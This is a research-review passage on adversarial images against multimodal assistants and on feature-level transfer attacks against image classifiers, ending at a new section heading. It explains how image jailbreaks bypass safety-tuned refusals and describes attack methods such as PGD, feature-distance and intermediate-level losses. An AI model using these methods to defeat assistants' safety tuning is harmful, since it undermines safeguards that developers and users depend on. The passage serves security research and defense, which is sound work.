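# Feature-level adversarial attacks and image jailbreaks of multimodal assistants

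## How multimodal assistants process images and how images can attack them

A multimodal assistant is a chatbot that accepts pictures as well as text and replies in text. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and many open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An adversarial image is one optimized to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. The changes to the picture are often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first studied adversarial images on image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into fixed categories, and later applied the methods to assistants.

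In most of these attacks, the attacker searches for pixel changes that make a particular output more likely. In a feature-level attack, the attacker instead searches for pixel changes that alter the network's internal representation of the image, which in turn changes the output.

### From pixels to a reply

In the most common design, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a connector converts those vectors into a form the language model can use. Researchers call such assistants adapter-based because the connector adapts a ready-made encoder to a ready-made language model.

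Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gemma 4 models convert images into tokens, the items in the sequence that a language model processes. If the limit is 280 image tokens, for example, the software resizes a square photograph of a dog to 768 by 768 pixels and cuts it into 2,304 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each containing only red, green and blue values. In the larger Gemma 4 models, a 27-layer encoder turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. Every layer also mixes in information from the other patches, so the vector for a patch of brown fur comes to include information about the dog around it. The model then merges each 3-by-3 block of vectors into one, which leaves 256 tokens for the language model.

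The encoder's vectors are of no use to a language model that has only ever processed words, and the connector solves this problem. It can be very simple. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built an assistant called LLaVA from the language model Vicuna and CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. Their connector was a single matrix:

H = W · Z

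Here Z holds the encoder's vectors, W is the trained matrix, and H holds vectors the same size as the language model's word vectors. The language model processes H and the user's words as one sequence and writes its reply a token at a time.

Liu and colleagues first trained W alone, then W and the language model together. They never changed CLIP, so anyone who downloads it can compute exactly what LLaVA's encoder produces for a given picture, without having LLaVA. By contrast, Alibaba's Qwen team (Qwen, 2025) started with a public encoder, SigLIP 2, and trained it further along with the rest of Qwen3-VL, so the encoder inside Qwen3-VL no longer matches the public one.

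In some assistants, earlier layers of the image encoder feed the language model directly. On a benchmark of science questions, Liu and colleagues got 90.92% accuracy with features from CLIP's second-to-last layer and 89.96% with features from its last. They guessed that the last layer captures more global, abstract properties of the picture, while the layer before it keeps more local detail. Qwen took features from three levels of the encoder and added them to the first three layers of the language model.

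### Models without a separate encoder

Early-fusion models process image and text tokens together in one network trained on both from the start. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) studies one such model, Meta's Chameleon. Chameleon turns an image into 1,024 vectors and replaces each one with a token from a fixed vocabulary. The network then processes these tokens the same way it processes text tokens.

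The replacement is a form of rounding, which makes attacks harder. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the token the same, while a larger change switches it abruptly to another. The standard attacks all follow gradients, and the rounding step gives them no gradient to follow. Rando and colleagues had to train a smooth approximation of this step before they could attack Chameleon through its images.

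Not all early-fusion models round. In the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, Google DeepMind replaced the vision encoder with a single matrix multiplication that maps each 48-by-48-pixel patch directly into the language model's input space. Matrix multiplication is smooth, so the obstacle in Chameleon comes from its discrete tokens, not from early fusion itself.

In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched series of models with and without a visual encoder. In the encoder-free models, the representations of image tokens moved away from their raw inputs at much earlier layers of the language model than in the models with encoders. Chen and colleagues conclude that those early layers act as an implicit encoder. An attacker who wants to disturb visual features in an encoder-free model would presumably have to target those layers.

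Papers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" inconsistently, so anyone comparing attack papers should check which design each study tested. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies LLaVA as late fusion. *Towards LLM-Centric Multimodal Fusion* (2025) and *Leveraging Visual Signals for Robust Token-Level Uncertainty in Vision-Language Generation* (2026) classify it as early fusion because the image vectors join the text before the language model starts processing. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a paper on jailbreak images, lists Llama 3.2 Vision under early fusion. But according to *Parameter Efficient Multimodal Instruction Tuning for Romanian Vision Language Models* (2025), that model has a separate vision transformer and a design close to LLaVA's.

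The same confusion affects claims about where the field is heading. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a growing shift to early fusion, but it uses the term for any model whose training includes images from the start. One of its examples, Kimi K2.5, has a vision encoder. Early fusion is the exception under the narrower definition. An and colleagues call encoder-based designs dominant, and Chen and colleagues write that most modern multimodal models have a pretrained encoder.

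### How an attacker alters an image

The attacker starts with an ordinary image and a loss, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to its goal. Because the steps from pixels to loss are smooth (or the attacker has made them so), the attacker can compute the gradient, which shows whether raising each pixel value slightly would raise or lower the loss. Text is harder to adjust this way because one word can't change gradually into another. Rando and colleagues note that this makes images easier to optimize than prompts, at least in adapter-based models.

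The perturbation budget limits how much the adversarial image can differ from the original. A common form caps the change to each pixel value, for example at 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. This limit appears in papers as 16/255, because pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker repeats one update many times:

δ′ = clip(δ − α · sign(∂L/∂δ), −ε, +ε)

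In this formula, δ is the current change to a pixel value, δ′ is the new change, L is the loss, α is the step size and ε is the budget. "Clip" is the projection in the method's name, and it keeps each change between −ε and ε.

Suppose a pixel's original red value is 120, the budget is 16 and the step size is 4. After some rounds the value stands at 134, so δ is 14. The gradient at this pixel is −0.3, which means that a higher value would lower the loss. PGD discards the 0.3, keeps the sign and raises the value by a full step, to 138. That is 18 away from the original, over the budget, so the projection brings it back to 136. The same thing happens to every other pixel value at once, and then the attacker recomputes the gradient. (A second clip keeps all values between 0 and 255.)

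Some attackers skip the projection. Rando and colleagues did so because a user who wants to break an assistant's rules doesn't need the image to look like anything in particular. The budget matters more when the image must not look suspicious to other people, as when a seller doctors a product photo that shoppers will see.

Attacks can be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong result in advance, such as classifying a photo of a dog as a cat, and uses a loss that decreases as the output gets closer to that result. In an untargeted attack, any wrong result counts as success, so the loss decreases as the output moves away from the right answer.

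PGD needs the model's internals, and companies do not publish those of their commercial assistants. So attackers optimize the image on a surrogate model, one they can download, and then try it on a target model whose internals they cannot reach. Transfer is the attack's success on a target model that it was not optimized against. (The word "target" does double duty here: a targeted attack has a chosen result, and a target model is the one under attack. An untargeted attack can still have a target model.)

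### Where the loss sits

PGD works with any loss that depends smoothly on the pixels. Output-level and feature-level attacks differ in their choice of loss, which can be applied in three main places.

| Where the loss sits | What the attacker optimizes | What the attacker needs | Name of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final output | The probability of a chosen reply, or a classifier's class scores | The whole model | Output-level |
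| Encoder's last layer | The distance between the image's final vectors and those of a reference image | The encoder | Feature-level |
| Earlier layers | The same kind of distance, measured at one or more layers before the last | The encoder, up to the layer in question | Feature-level, and more specifically intermediate-layer |

In an output-level attack on an assistant, the attacker chooses a reply, such as "This is a cat", and adjusts the pixels of the dog photo until that reply becomes likely. This requires computing the gradient back through the language model, the connector and the encoder. In a feature-level attack, which doesn't use the language model, the attacker runs a real photo of a cat through the encoder, records its vectors, and adjusts the dog photo until its vectors are close to the cat's. An untargeted version moves the vectors away from those of the original dog photo.

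When CLIP is used alone to match pictures with captions, its last layer is the output. Inside an assistant, that layer is an intermediate one, because the connector and the entire language model come after it. An attack on CLIP's last layer therefore counts as feature-level with respect to the assistant, though it does not use the earlier layers that intermediate-layer attacks are named for. In LLaVA's best variant, which takes features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, the last layer does not affect the reply.

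Some methods combine an output-level loss with a feature-level one. Lin and colleagues, for example, use a loss on the wording of the reply and add a term computed on the model's layer features. The results of such a method do not by themselves show which loss was responsible.

### Changing pixels and changing activations

A feature-level attack still changes pixels. Its loss concerns the activations, the numbers that the network computes inside its layers, but the only way the attacker has of moving them is to edit the image. There is also a direct activation attack, in which the attacker leaves the image alone and edits the activations themselves while the model runs. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, write the difference down for a simple network that computes features φ(x) from an input x and multiplies them by weights w:

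- pixel change: w · φ(x + δ)
- direct activation change: w · (φ(x) + δ)

In the upper formula, δ passes through φ, so it can only produce features that some image could produce, while in the lower one δ can be anything. The difference also matters in practice, because anyone can upload an altered image to a commercial assistant, but nobody outside the company can edit the assistant's activations.

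Gupta and colleagues call direct activation attacks "representation-space attacks", which readers could confuse with feature-level attacks. They found that these attacks mostly failed to transfer between image classifiers, while attacks on pixels did transfer. This doesn't show that feature-level attacks transfer badly, because all their pixel attacks on classifiers used an output-level loss rather than a loss on features.

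Gupta and colleagues argue that in an adapter-based assistant, where the language model learned from text, an image acts like an edit to the language model's activations. They therefore place image jailbreaks in the representation-space group. This may well explain why image jailbreaks transfer poorly, but calling them representation-space attacks obscures the fact that the attacker could change only pixels. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) tried to establish a shared vocabulary in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy and glossary for the US standards agency NIST, but individual papers still choose their own terms.

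### Wrong descriptions and broken refusals

Before release, developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, a step known as safety tuning. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4 cover dangerous instructions, hate speech, harassment and sexual content, among other things. The company also removed unsafe model outputs from the data for the later stages of training.

Safety-tuned models usually refuse harmful requests, but not always. Rando and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon model on 80 harmful requests with no attack. According to two judge models, one for harm and one for refusal, it refused 77.5% of them and gave an unsafe answer to 2.5%. The other 20% of replies were neither refusals nor unsafe. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, therefore means little without the no-attack rate for comparison. It also depends on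 the judge and the number of tries per request.

An attacker can have two different goals with such an assistant. A misperception attack makes it describe something that is not in the image. For example, a user uploads the doctored photo of a dog, asks what it shows, and gets a fluent paragraph about a cat. The assistant has broken no rule by answering, because the question is permitted, but its answer is wrong, and anyone who looks at the photo can tell.

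An image jailbreak makes a safety-tuned assistant comply with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. As a mild example, an assistant might refuse to write a cruel poem about a classmate, then write it when the user repeats the request and attaches an adversarial image that looks like a garden. The attack changes what the assistant is willing to do, so the assistant may still describe the garden accurately if asked. Researchers call an image universal when it has this effect on many different requests.

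Making an assistant misperceive an image is weak evidence that a similar attack can jailbreak it. An attacker who wants a dog to pass as a cat has an obvious target in feature space, because real photos of cats exist and any competent encoder must represent them somehow. Two encoders trained on similar pictures may well represent them similarly, which would help the attack transfer. No photo provides a comparable target for "comply with this request". Refusal depends on how the language model handles the request, and the image can influence that only through the connector, which differs between assistants.

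A defensive filter that restores the correct description of a doctored photo may not restore the model's refusal of a harmful request. Either protection can also fail under an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defense.

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* and found that jailbreak images rarely transferred between them. They used an output-level loss, the probability of a harmful reply. The failure to transfer has at least two possible explanations. Perhaps the loss was applied at the wrong level, and a feature-level attack would have transferred between assistants, as such attacks are said to do between image classifiers. Or perhaps feature-level attacks transfer well only when the goal is a wrong description, and changing the loss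 to a feature-level one does little for an attacker who needs the assistant to comply.

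## How feature-level attacks use a network's intermediate layers

An attacker who optimizes an image against one classifier's final output can fool that classifier almost every time, but other classifiers often still label the image correctly. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits to details of the first classifier that other networks don't share. Researchers developed feature-level attacks, which target intermediate layers, in the hope that different networks are more alike there than at the output.

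Most of this work used convolutional networks, which were the standard image classifiers until about 2020. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a channel, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each location. A layer's channels make up its feature map, and the next layer applies its own filters to that map.

### The shared-features hypothesis

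Huang, Gu and colleagues (2018) stated the idea behind most of these attacks in *Intermediate Level Adversarial Attack for Enhanced Transferability*. They supposed that the early layers of different networks compute similar simple features, such as edges, and that beyond some depth the networks build high-level features differently. If so, an attacker should target the last layer whose features are still general enough to have counterparts in other networks. Attacking a later layer disturbs features that only the surrogate has. A disturbance at a much earlier layer affects shared features but may fade as it passes through the many layers that follow.

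Two classifiers that label the dog photo "terrier" might both have channels for fur and for floppy ears but combine them differently. Pixel changes that wipe out those channels would disrupt both classifiers, while changes that exploit the first classifier's way of combining them would disrupt only the first.

Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, trace the hypothesis to research on reusing networks by Yosinski and colleagues, who showed that one network's features are useful to another and measured how they become more specialized with depth. For a feature-level attack to transfer, Inkawhich and colleagues write, small pixel changes must be able to move the features far enough to alter the classification, and the other network must have learned similar features. If the attacker wants a particular wrong class,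 that class must also lie in a similar direction from the original image in both networks' feature spaces. They add that nobody can establish definitively whether two networks have learned the same features. The support for the hypothesis is therefore mostly indirect and comes from how well attacks at different depths transfer.

Better evidence supports a related claim, that output-level attacks leave much of a network's internal representation intact. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) reconstructed images from the features of attacked photos. After an output-level attack, the reconstruction looked very much like the one from the clean photo. They also measured the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way, between clean and attacked features just before the class scores. On ResNet-152, three output-level attacks produced distances of 0.37 to 0.60, while their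 own feature-level attack produced 0.81. The gap was much smaller on Inception-V3, with 0.41 to 0.51 for the output-level attacks and 0.55 for theirs. So an output-level attack can change the surrogate's answer while leaving much of the evidence for the right answer in its features, and another network might use similar evidence to answer correctly.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, noticed that as they ran a basic output-level attack for more steps, it distorted the surrogate's features less and the images transferred less well. When they added momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next, neither declined. This is only a correlation, but it led them to maximize the distortion directly.

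### Pushing features away from the original

Write f(x) for the surrogate's feature map of the original image at some chosen layer, and f(x′) for its feature map of the adversarial image. Naseer and colleagues maximize the distance between the two:

maximize ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖

If a feature map had only two values and the attack changed them from (2, 5) to (5, 1), the difference would be (3, −4) and the distance would be 5. The pixels stay within the usual perturbation budget throughout. The attacker has to start with a little random noise, because when the two images are identical, the distance is zero and the gradient gives no useful direction.

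This loss doesn't involve classification and needs no class labels, so an attacker can try the same image against a network that locates or outlines objects. Naseer and colleagues used a single layer in the third block of VGG-16, a fairly shallow classifier. Using more layers did not notably help. The choice of surrogate mattered a good deal, and they reported that Inception and ResNet networks didn't allow enough distortion within the budget for this type of attack.

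Other papers use feature-distance losses in different settings. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, the attacker uses the loss to train a second network that generates perturbations, instead of optimizing each image separately. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability for Hyperspectral Image Classification Using 3D Structure-invariant Transformation* (2025) applies a weighted version of the loss to hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light instead of three colors.

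Zhou, Hou and colleagues described a hybrid attack in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, published in the same year as the attack by Naseer and colleagues. The hybrid maximized the ordinary classification loss together with the feature distances at many layers. Zhou and colleagues argued that gradients from a deep network's final output become very small by the time they reach the pixels, whereas gradients from intermediate layers pass through fewer layers. Before measuring the distances, they compressed large feature values so that a few could not dominate the total.

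Zhou and colleagues also added a term that rewards smooth perturbations. It averages the pixel changes over small neighborhoods and adds up the absolute values of the averages. If neighboring pixels alternate between changes of +8 and −8, the averages are close to zero and the term gives almost no reward, while a patch in which every pixel changes by +8 gets the full 8. They reasoned that convolutional filters tend to average away fine alternating noise before it can affect the output. Using the smoothness term without the feature term improved the attack against all four classifiers that had trained on adversarial images, so part of the method's success against these classifiers doesn't come from the feature term. The attack became slightly worse against two ordinary classifiers.

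Maximizing distance is a flawed objective because it doesn't distinguish features that support the correct class from features that count against it. A channel for wheels, for example, is evidence against "dog". If the attack suppresses a weak wheel activation along with the fur features, both changes increase the distance, but suppressing the wheel activation helps the classifier.

Ganeshan and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds. Their Feature Disruptive Attack compares each value in the feature map with the average across all channels at the same location. It treats values above the average as support for the current answer and lowers them, and it raises the rest. At each layer the attacker maximizes

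log ‖values that started below average‖ − log ‖values that started above average‖

and adds this up over all the layers. Suppose three channels have values 8, 1 and 3 at one location, so that the average is 4. The 8 is the only value above it, and the score starts at −0.93. If the attack changes the three values to 4, 4 and 5, the score rises to 0.47. The strong feature has weakened and two features that were barely present have become prominent. Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high value does not always support the current answer, but they found the rule good enough in practice.

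In *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019) attack a network by minimizing the standard deviation of all the values in one layer's feature map. They reasoned that a feature map with very low contrast should be hard to make out, as a photograph would be. The loss reaches its optimum when all the values are equal, according to an earlier paper on the method, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (2019).

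A small example shows why this lowers the correct score. Say there are two features, with values (5, 1), and the class scores are weighted sums of them. "Dog" has weights (2, 0) and "cat" has weights (0, 2), so dog scores 10 and cat scores 2. If the attack flattens the features to (4, 2), the scores become 8 and 4. At (3, 3) both classes score 6, and nothing is left to distinguish them. In general, Lu and colleagues show that a small step of this kind changes the correct class's score in proportion to

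−Cov(w, a) / Std(a)

where a holds the features and w the weights of the correct class. The covariance is positive when the class puts its large weights on the features that are strong in this image, as one would expect for a correctly classified image. The argument has a gap, though. It shows that the correct score falls, but the classification changes only if some other class overtakes it.

### Moving features toward another image

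None of the pure feature losses so far lets the attacker choose the wrong answer. For that, Inkawhich and colleagues minimized the distance to the features of a second image t:

minimize ‖f(x′) − f(t)‖

The earlier example, in which a dog photo's vectors move toward those of a cat, uses this loss. Inkawhich and colleagues chose a random target class for each image and kept a small library of pictures from every class. They took the target-class picture whose features were farthest from the original's, then updated the original's pixels for ten steps, using momentum.

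On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Inkawhich and colleagues' best attack from one classifier (DenseNet-121) to another (ResNet-50) produced the chosen class for about three quarters of the images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best attack between the same two designs made ResNet-50 misclassify about 81% of the images but produced the chosen class for only 2.6%. They concluded that the two ImageNet networks were similar in the direction toward a nearby class boundary but not in the overall layout of the classes.

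As one remedy, they suggested aiming at the center of many pictures of the target class, since a single picture may be a poor guide to where the class lies. In the follow-up *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) perturbed several layers at once so that the image would resemble the target class throughout the network.

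### Weighting features by importance

By 2021 researchers had begun to ask which features were worth attacking. In *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021) argued that much of the disruption from earlier losses fell on "noisy" features. A classifier learns any pattern that helps during training, including faint ones that have little to do with the object. These faint patterns differ between networks, so attacking them in one network doesn't help fool another.

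Their Feature Importance-aware Attack first estimates how much each feature matters. The attacker makes many copies of the original image and blanks out random pixels in each. For every copy, the attacker computes the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to the feature map. This shows how much the score would rise if each feature were slightly stronger. Averaging the gradients over all the copies gives a set of weights Δ. With these weights fixed, the attacker changes the pixels to

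minimize Σ Δ · f(x′)

where the sum runs over every value in the feature map. This lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative ones.

The averaging is meant to remove features that matter only by accident. Suppose that on three masked copies the gradient for an ear feature is 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, while the gradient for a feature that responds to background specks is 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The two features look equally important on the first copy alone. Over all three copies, the ear feature's gradient averages 0.9 and the speck feature's averages 0, so the attack ignores the speck feature.

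Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that gradients can miss important features because of saturation. Suppose a class score equals a feature's value up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher value. If the feature has the value 4 in an image, making it slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero even though the feature accounts for the entire score.

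The Neuron Attribution-based Attack solves this by fading the image in from black in small steps and averaging the gradient over all of them. Here y is a feature's value in the actual image, y₀ its value for a black image, and F the classifier's output:

attribution ≈ (y − y₀) · (average of ∂F/∂y along the way)

In the example, the feature grows from 0 to 4 as the image fades in. The gradient is 1 for the first quarter of the fade and 0 afterwards, so it averages 0.25. The attribution is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the whole score. The attacker then minimizes the total attribution, weighting positive and negative features separately.

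This formula is a shortcut for the exact calculation, which Zhang and colleagues say would take nearly a million gradient operations at each step for a typical layer. They reduced this to one by assuming that the gradients before and after the chosen layer are uncorrelated as the image fades in. They don't prove this assumption, and support it only by noting that the two parts of the network are separate in most traditional designs.

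Both importance attacks compute their weights from class scores, which the simple distance loss does not need. An attacker who has only a vision encoder would have to use a substitute, such as the image's similarity to a caption.

Much of the later work keeps the weighted sum but changes how the attacker obtains the weights. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, describes examples such as the Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack, which updates the weights iteratively with momentum, and the Multi-Feature Attention Attack, which accumulates gradients from deeper layers back to shallower ones. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) adapts importance weights to targeted attacks. The attacker starts from an existing adversarial image and computes one set of weights for the target class and another for the original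 class. Further optimization then pushes the image's features toward the target class and away from the original class.

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability*, questioned the use of masked copies to compute the weights. Blanking out pixels mainly disturbs a picture's larger shapes, but convolutional networks also rely heavily on fine detail such as texture and edges. To test this, they computed the weights from copies with noise added only to the fine detail. The resulting attacks transferred better to seven other classifiers than the baseline did, and transfer improved further as the noise covered a wider range of detail.

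Their attack, SAFER, therefore disturbs both content and texture. It scrambles the content by replacing random blocks of each copy with blocks from a picture of another class. To disturb the texture, it then converts the copy into a spectrum of coarse and fine patterns, adds a rotated version of that spectrum to the original, and converts the result back into an image. The loss is the same weighted sum that Wang and colleagues used. SAFER outperformed the earlier importance attacks in their tests, but the improvement may not depend on the distinction between content and texture, because more varied copies might by themselves give steadier weights.

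### The Intermediate Level Attack

Rather than estimate which features matter, an attacker can take an adversarial image that already works on the surrogate and copy the direction in which it moved the features. Huang and colleagues introduced this Intermediate Level Attack in 2018. A revised version followed from Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack*. The revised version works as follows:

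1. Run an ordinary output-level attack on the surrogate for a few steps, for example ten. Call the resulting image x₁.
2. Choose a layer and record the displacement d = f(x₁) − f(x), which is how far, and in what direction, the attack moved the features of the original image.
3. Go back to the original image and search for a new adversarial image x′ within the same budget. This time, maximize the projection of its displacement f(x′) − f(x) onto d.

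The projection is the length of the new displacement measured along the direction of d, so movement in any other direction counts for nothing. (The 2018 version used a slightly different loss and continued from x₁ instead of going back to the original.)

Suppose the layer has two features and the recorded displacement is (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker compares two candidate images that both fit the budget. One moves the features by (9, 1) and the other by (4.8, 6.4).

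The first candidate has length √(81 + 1) ≈ 9.06 and projection (9·3 + 1·4)/5 = 6.2. The second has length 8 and projection (4.8·3 + 6.4·4)/5 = 8. An attacker who maximizes distance would choose the first, while one who uses the projection loss would choose the second, which moves the features less far but entirely in the direction already known to cause errors.

Huang and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting this to transfer. First, an output-level attack overfits, but its images still transfer much better than random noise, so its direction must be at least roughly right for other networks. Second, larger perturbations generally work better, but making a perturbation larger in pixels also makes it more visible. Two images can look equally close to the original while one changes the features much more, so a perturbation can grow in feature space without becoming more visible.

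The 2018 loss lets the attacker choose how much size counts relative to direction. It adds the cosine of the angle between the two displacements to α times the ratio of their lengths. With α = 1, the candidates above score 2.50 and 2.60, so the second still ranks higher. With α = 3, the value Huang and colleagues used in their basic experiments, the scores are 6.12 and 5.80, so the first ranks higher. In 2019 they found that a well-chosen α worked slightly better than the plain projection. But the best value varied by target model, and an attacker without access to the target has no direct way to find it.

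This attack and the Feature Importance-aware Attack are based on different reasoning, but both use a weighted sum of the features as their loss, with fixed weights. The Feature Importance-aware Attack takes its weights from averaged gradients, while this attack takes them from a recorded displacement.

### Using many displacements, or only one stage

The Intermediate Level Attack uses only the displacement from the last step of an iterative attack. In *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) recorded the displacement and the classification loss after every step, then fitted a linear regression that predicts the loss from the displacement. The regression weights replace d as the direction to follow. If the attacker records only one displacement, the method reduces to the original attack.

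The regression itself mattered little. Li and colleagues could reduce it to a sum of the displacements, each multiplied by its loss. For example, if the displacements are (1, 2) with a loss of 1 and (3, 4) with a loss of 2, the new direction is (7, 10). On CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes, attacks using this sum succeeded 79.4% of the time on average, compared with 79.6% for the best regression. They also found that directions from the first ten steps of an attack transferred better than those from a hundred steps, presumably because the later steps overfit to the surrogate.

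*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) identified a flaw in both methods. The projection counts movement along d but doesn't penalize movement in other directions. A third candidate, (11, 3), has a projection of 9 onto (3, 4), which beats the perfectly aligned candidate's 8 even though it points well away from (3, 4). The paper found that such drift makes the attack less effective. In a test with two networks that had identical early layers, the Intermediate Level Attack's displacements had a cosine of about 0.90 with the recorded direction. They did less damage to the second network than shorter displacements that were exactly aligned.

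The method controls the direction and size of the feature displacement in a single stage. At each step, the attacker computes the displacement at the chosen layer, divides it by a constant γ, adds the result to the original features, and passes the sum through the rest of the network. The attacker then changes the pixels to maximize the classification loss.

Suppose γ is 10 and the current image displaces the features by (30, 40). The later layers receive a displacement of only (3, 4), and the attacker adjusts the pixels until this smaller displacement causes errors. The finished image produces the full (30, 40), which points in the same direction and is ten times as long. Because the later layers are not linear, the full displacement is not necessarily ten times as damaging, and a very large γ gives less assurance that it will cause errors.

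Li and colleagues classify this as an intermediate-level attack, but by the definitions used for the other attacks it is a hybrid, because its loss is computed on the class scores. With γ = 1 it becomes an ordinary output-level attack. Its success suggests that the size and direction of the movement in the features may help transfer, regardless of where the loss is computed.

### Choosing a layer without access to the target

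The attacker would have to send the target a great many images to find the best layer by testing every option. Ganeshan and colleagues avoided the choice by using every layer, as did Zhou and colleagues on most networks. For attacks on a single layer, the choice can matter a lot. In 2018, Huang and colleagues tried seven layers of a ResNet18 surrogate, from the first to the last. Another classifier, GoogLeNet, labeled 36% of the images correctly after an attack on the third of ResNet18's four main blocks, compared with 44% for the second block and 57% for the fourth. The attack on the fourth block was hardly better than an ordinary output-level attack, after which GoogLeNet labeled 59% correctly.

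The attacker can find this layer using only the surrogate. They run the Intermediate Level Attack once for each candidate layer and, after each run, measure the ratio of the new displacement's length to the old one's at every layer of the network. The ratio usually peaks at the layer under attack, which means that the features there could be pushed farther. The peak disappears when the attack targets the last layers, so the attacker picks the latest layer that still has one.

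This rule found the best layer, or one nearly as good, for all four networks that Huang and colleagues tested. The GoogLeNet result does not fit the shared-features hypothesis very well. With GoogLeNet as the surrogate, the rule selected a layer near the end, which performed almost as well as the best layer, near the beginning. If networks shared their features up to one point and then diverged, one would expect a single best depth.

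In 2019, Huang and colleagues explained the advantage of middle layers differently. They estimated the direction that would fool as many networks as possible, and found that an ordinary attack's displacement gets closer to it in deeper layers, which favors later layers. Later layers are also favored because the part of the network after them is more nearly linear, and the projection loss amounts to a linear approximation of the boundary between classes. In the last few layers, however, the surrogate's boundary is straighter than the boundary that networks have in common, so the approximation becomes misleading.

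They tested part of this account by adding three extra layers near the end of ResNet18. Transfer fell steeply toward the end of the network when the extra layers were purely linear, and fell less when they were nonlinear. This supports a role for linearity but doesn't rule out that features also diverge.

Lu and colleagues use a simpler indicator for their contrast-reducing attack, choosing the layer where the attack most reduces the standard deviation of the layer's values. In VGG-16 this was a middle layer, where the attack also did the most damage to other networks. The pixel budget prevents a large reduction in the first layers, and the values near the output already vary too little to be reduced much.

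Inkawhich and colleagues plotted attack success against layer depth and got curves of the same shape for different target networks, so an attacker could find the best layer by testing on a second downloaded model and then use that layer against the real target. The curves depended on the surrogate and its training data, however. For DenseNet-121, a deep layer was best on CIFAR-10 and an early one on ImageNet. The better layers tended to be those that separated images of different classes well, but Inkawhich and colleagues did not consider any of their explanations conclusive.

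The choice of layer may matter less for newer attacks. The 2023 attack by Li and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged more than 53% success on ImageNet at each of the first eleven positions they tried, including the first layer.

### From convolutional networks to vision transformers

In tests by Li and colleagues in 2023, attacks built on a convolutional surrogate transferred much less often to vision transformers, the patch-based networks that serve as encoders in most multimodal assistants, than to other convolutional networks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a budget of 8/255 and no particular target class, the 2023 attack fooled seven convolutional networks between 65% and 91% of the time and four transformers between 20% and 27% of the time. An ordinary output-level attack fooled the same transformers only about 4% to 5% of the time.

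A natural explanation under the hypothesis is that a convolutional network and a transformer have fewer features in common, so the attack has less to exploit. But the type of network can't be the only factor, because ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was also fairly resistant, at 45%. Differences in training might account for some of the gap.

An attacker can instead use a transformer as the surrogate. Most of the losses carry over directly, since the attacker can compute a distance or a projection on a list of patch vectors as easily as on a feature map. Zhou and colleagues' justification for their smoothness term does not carry over directly, because it relies on the averaging effect of convolutional filters. Reducing contrast may also work less well, because transformers normally rescale each patch's vector to a standard spread before processing it, which would undo part of the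 flattening.

It is also uncertain whether the rules for choosing a layer apply to transformers. Huang et al. and Inkawhich et al. developed their rules entirely on convolutional networks, where early filters cover only a small area and later layers combine their results into larger shapes. In a transformer, even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners of the image, so there is less reason to expect the shared features to end at a similar depth. An attacker would have to test the layers again, on the surrogate or a stand-in.

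## Controlled comparisons of transfer between image classifiers

Feature-level attacks transfer between image classifiers better than the simplest output-level attacks. It is much less clear that they transfer better than the best output-level attacks, because the original papers often compared a new loss with a weak baseline. Three benchmarks have since each compared at least two dozen attacks under the same settings, and their results are less favorable to feature-level attacks than the original papers' results.

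Most of these tests are untargeted. Some papers report the target classifier's accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate. Subtracting this accuracy from 100% gives the error rate, which is comparable to a success rate if the classifier makes few errors without an attack.

### The original results for the Intermediate Level Attack

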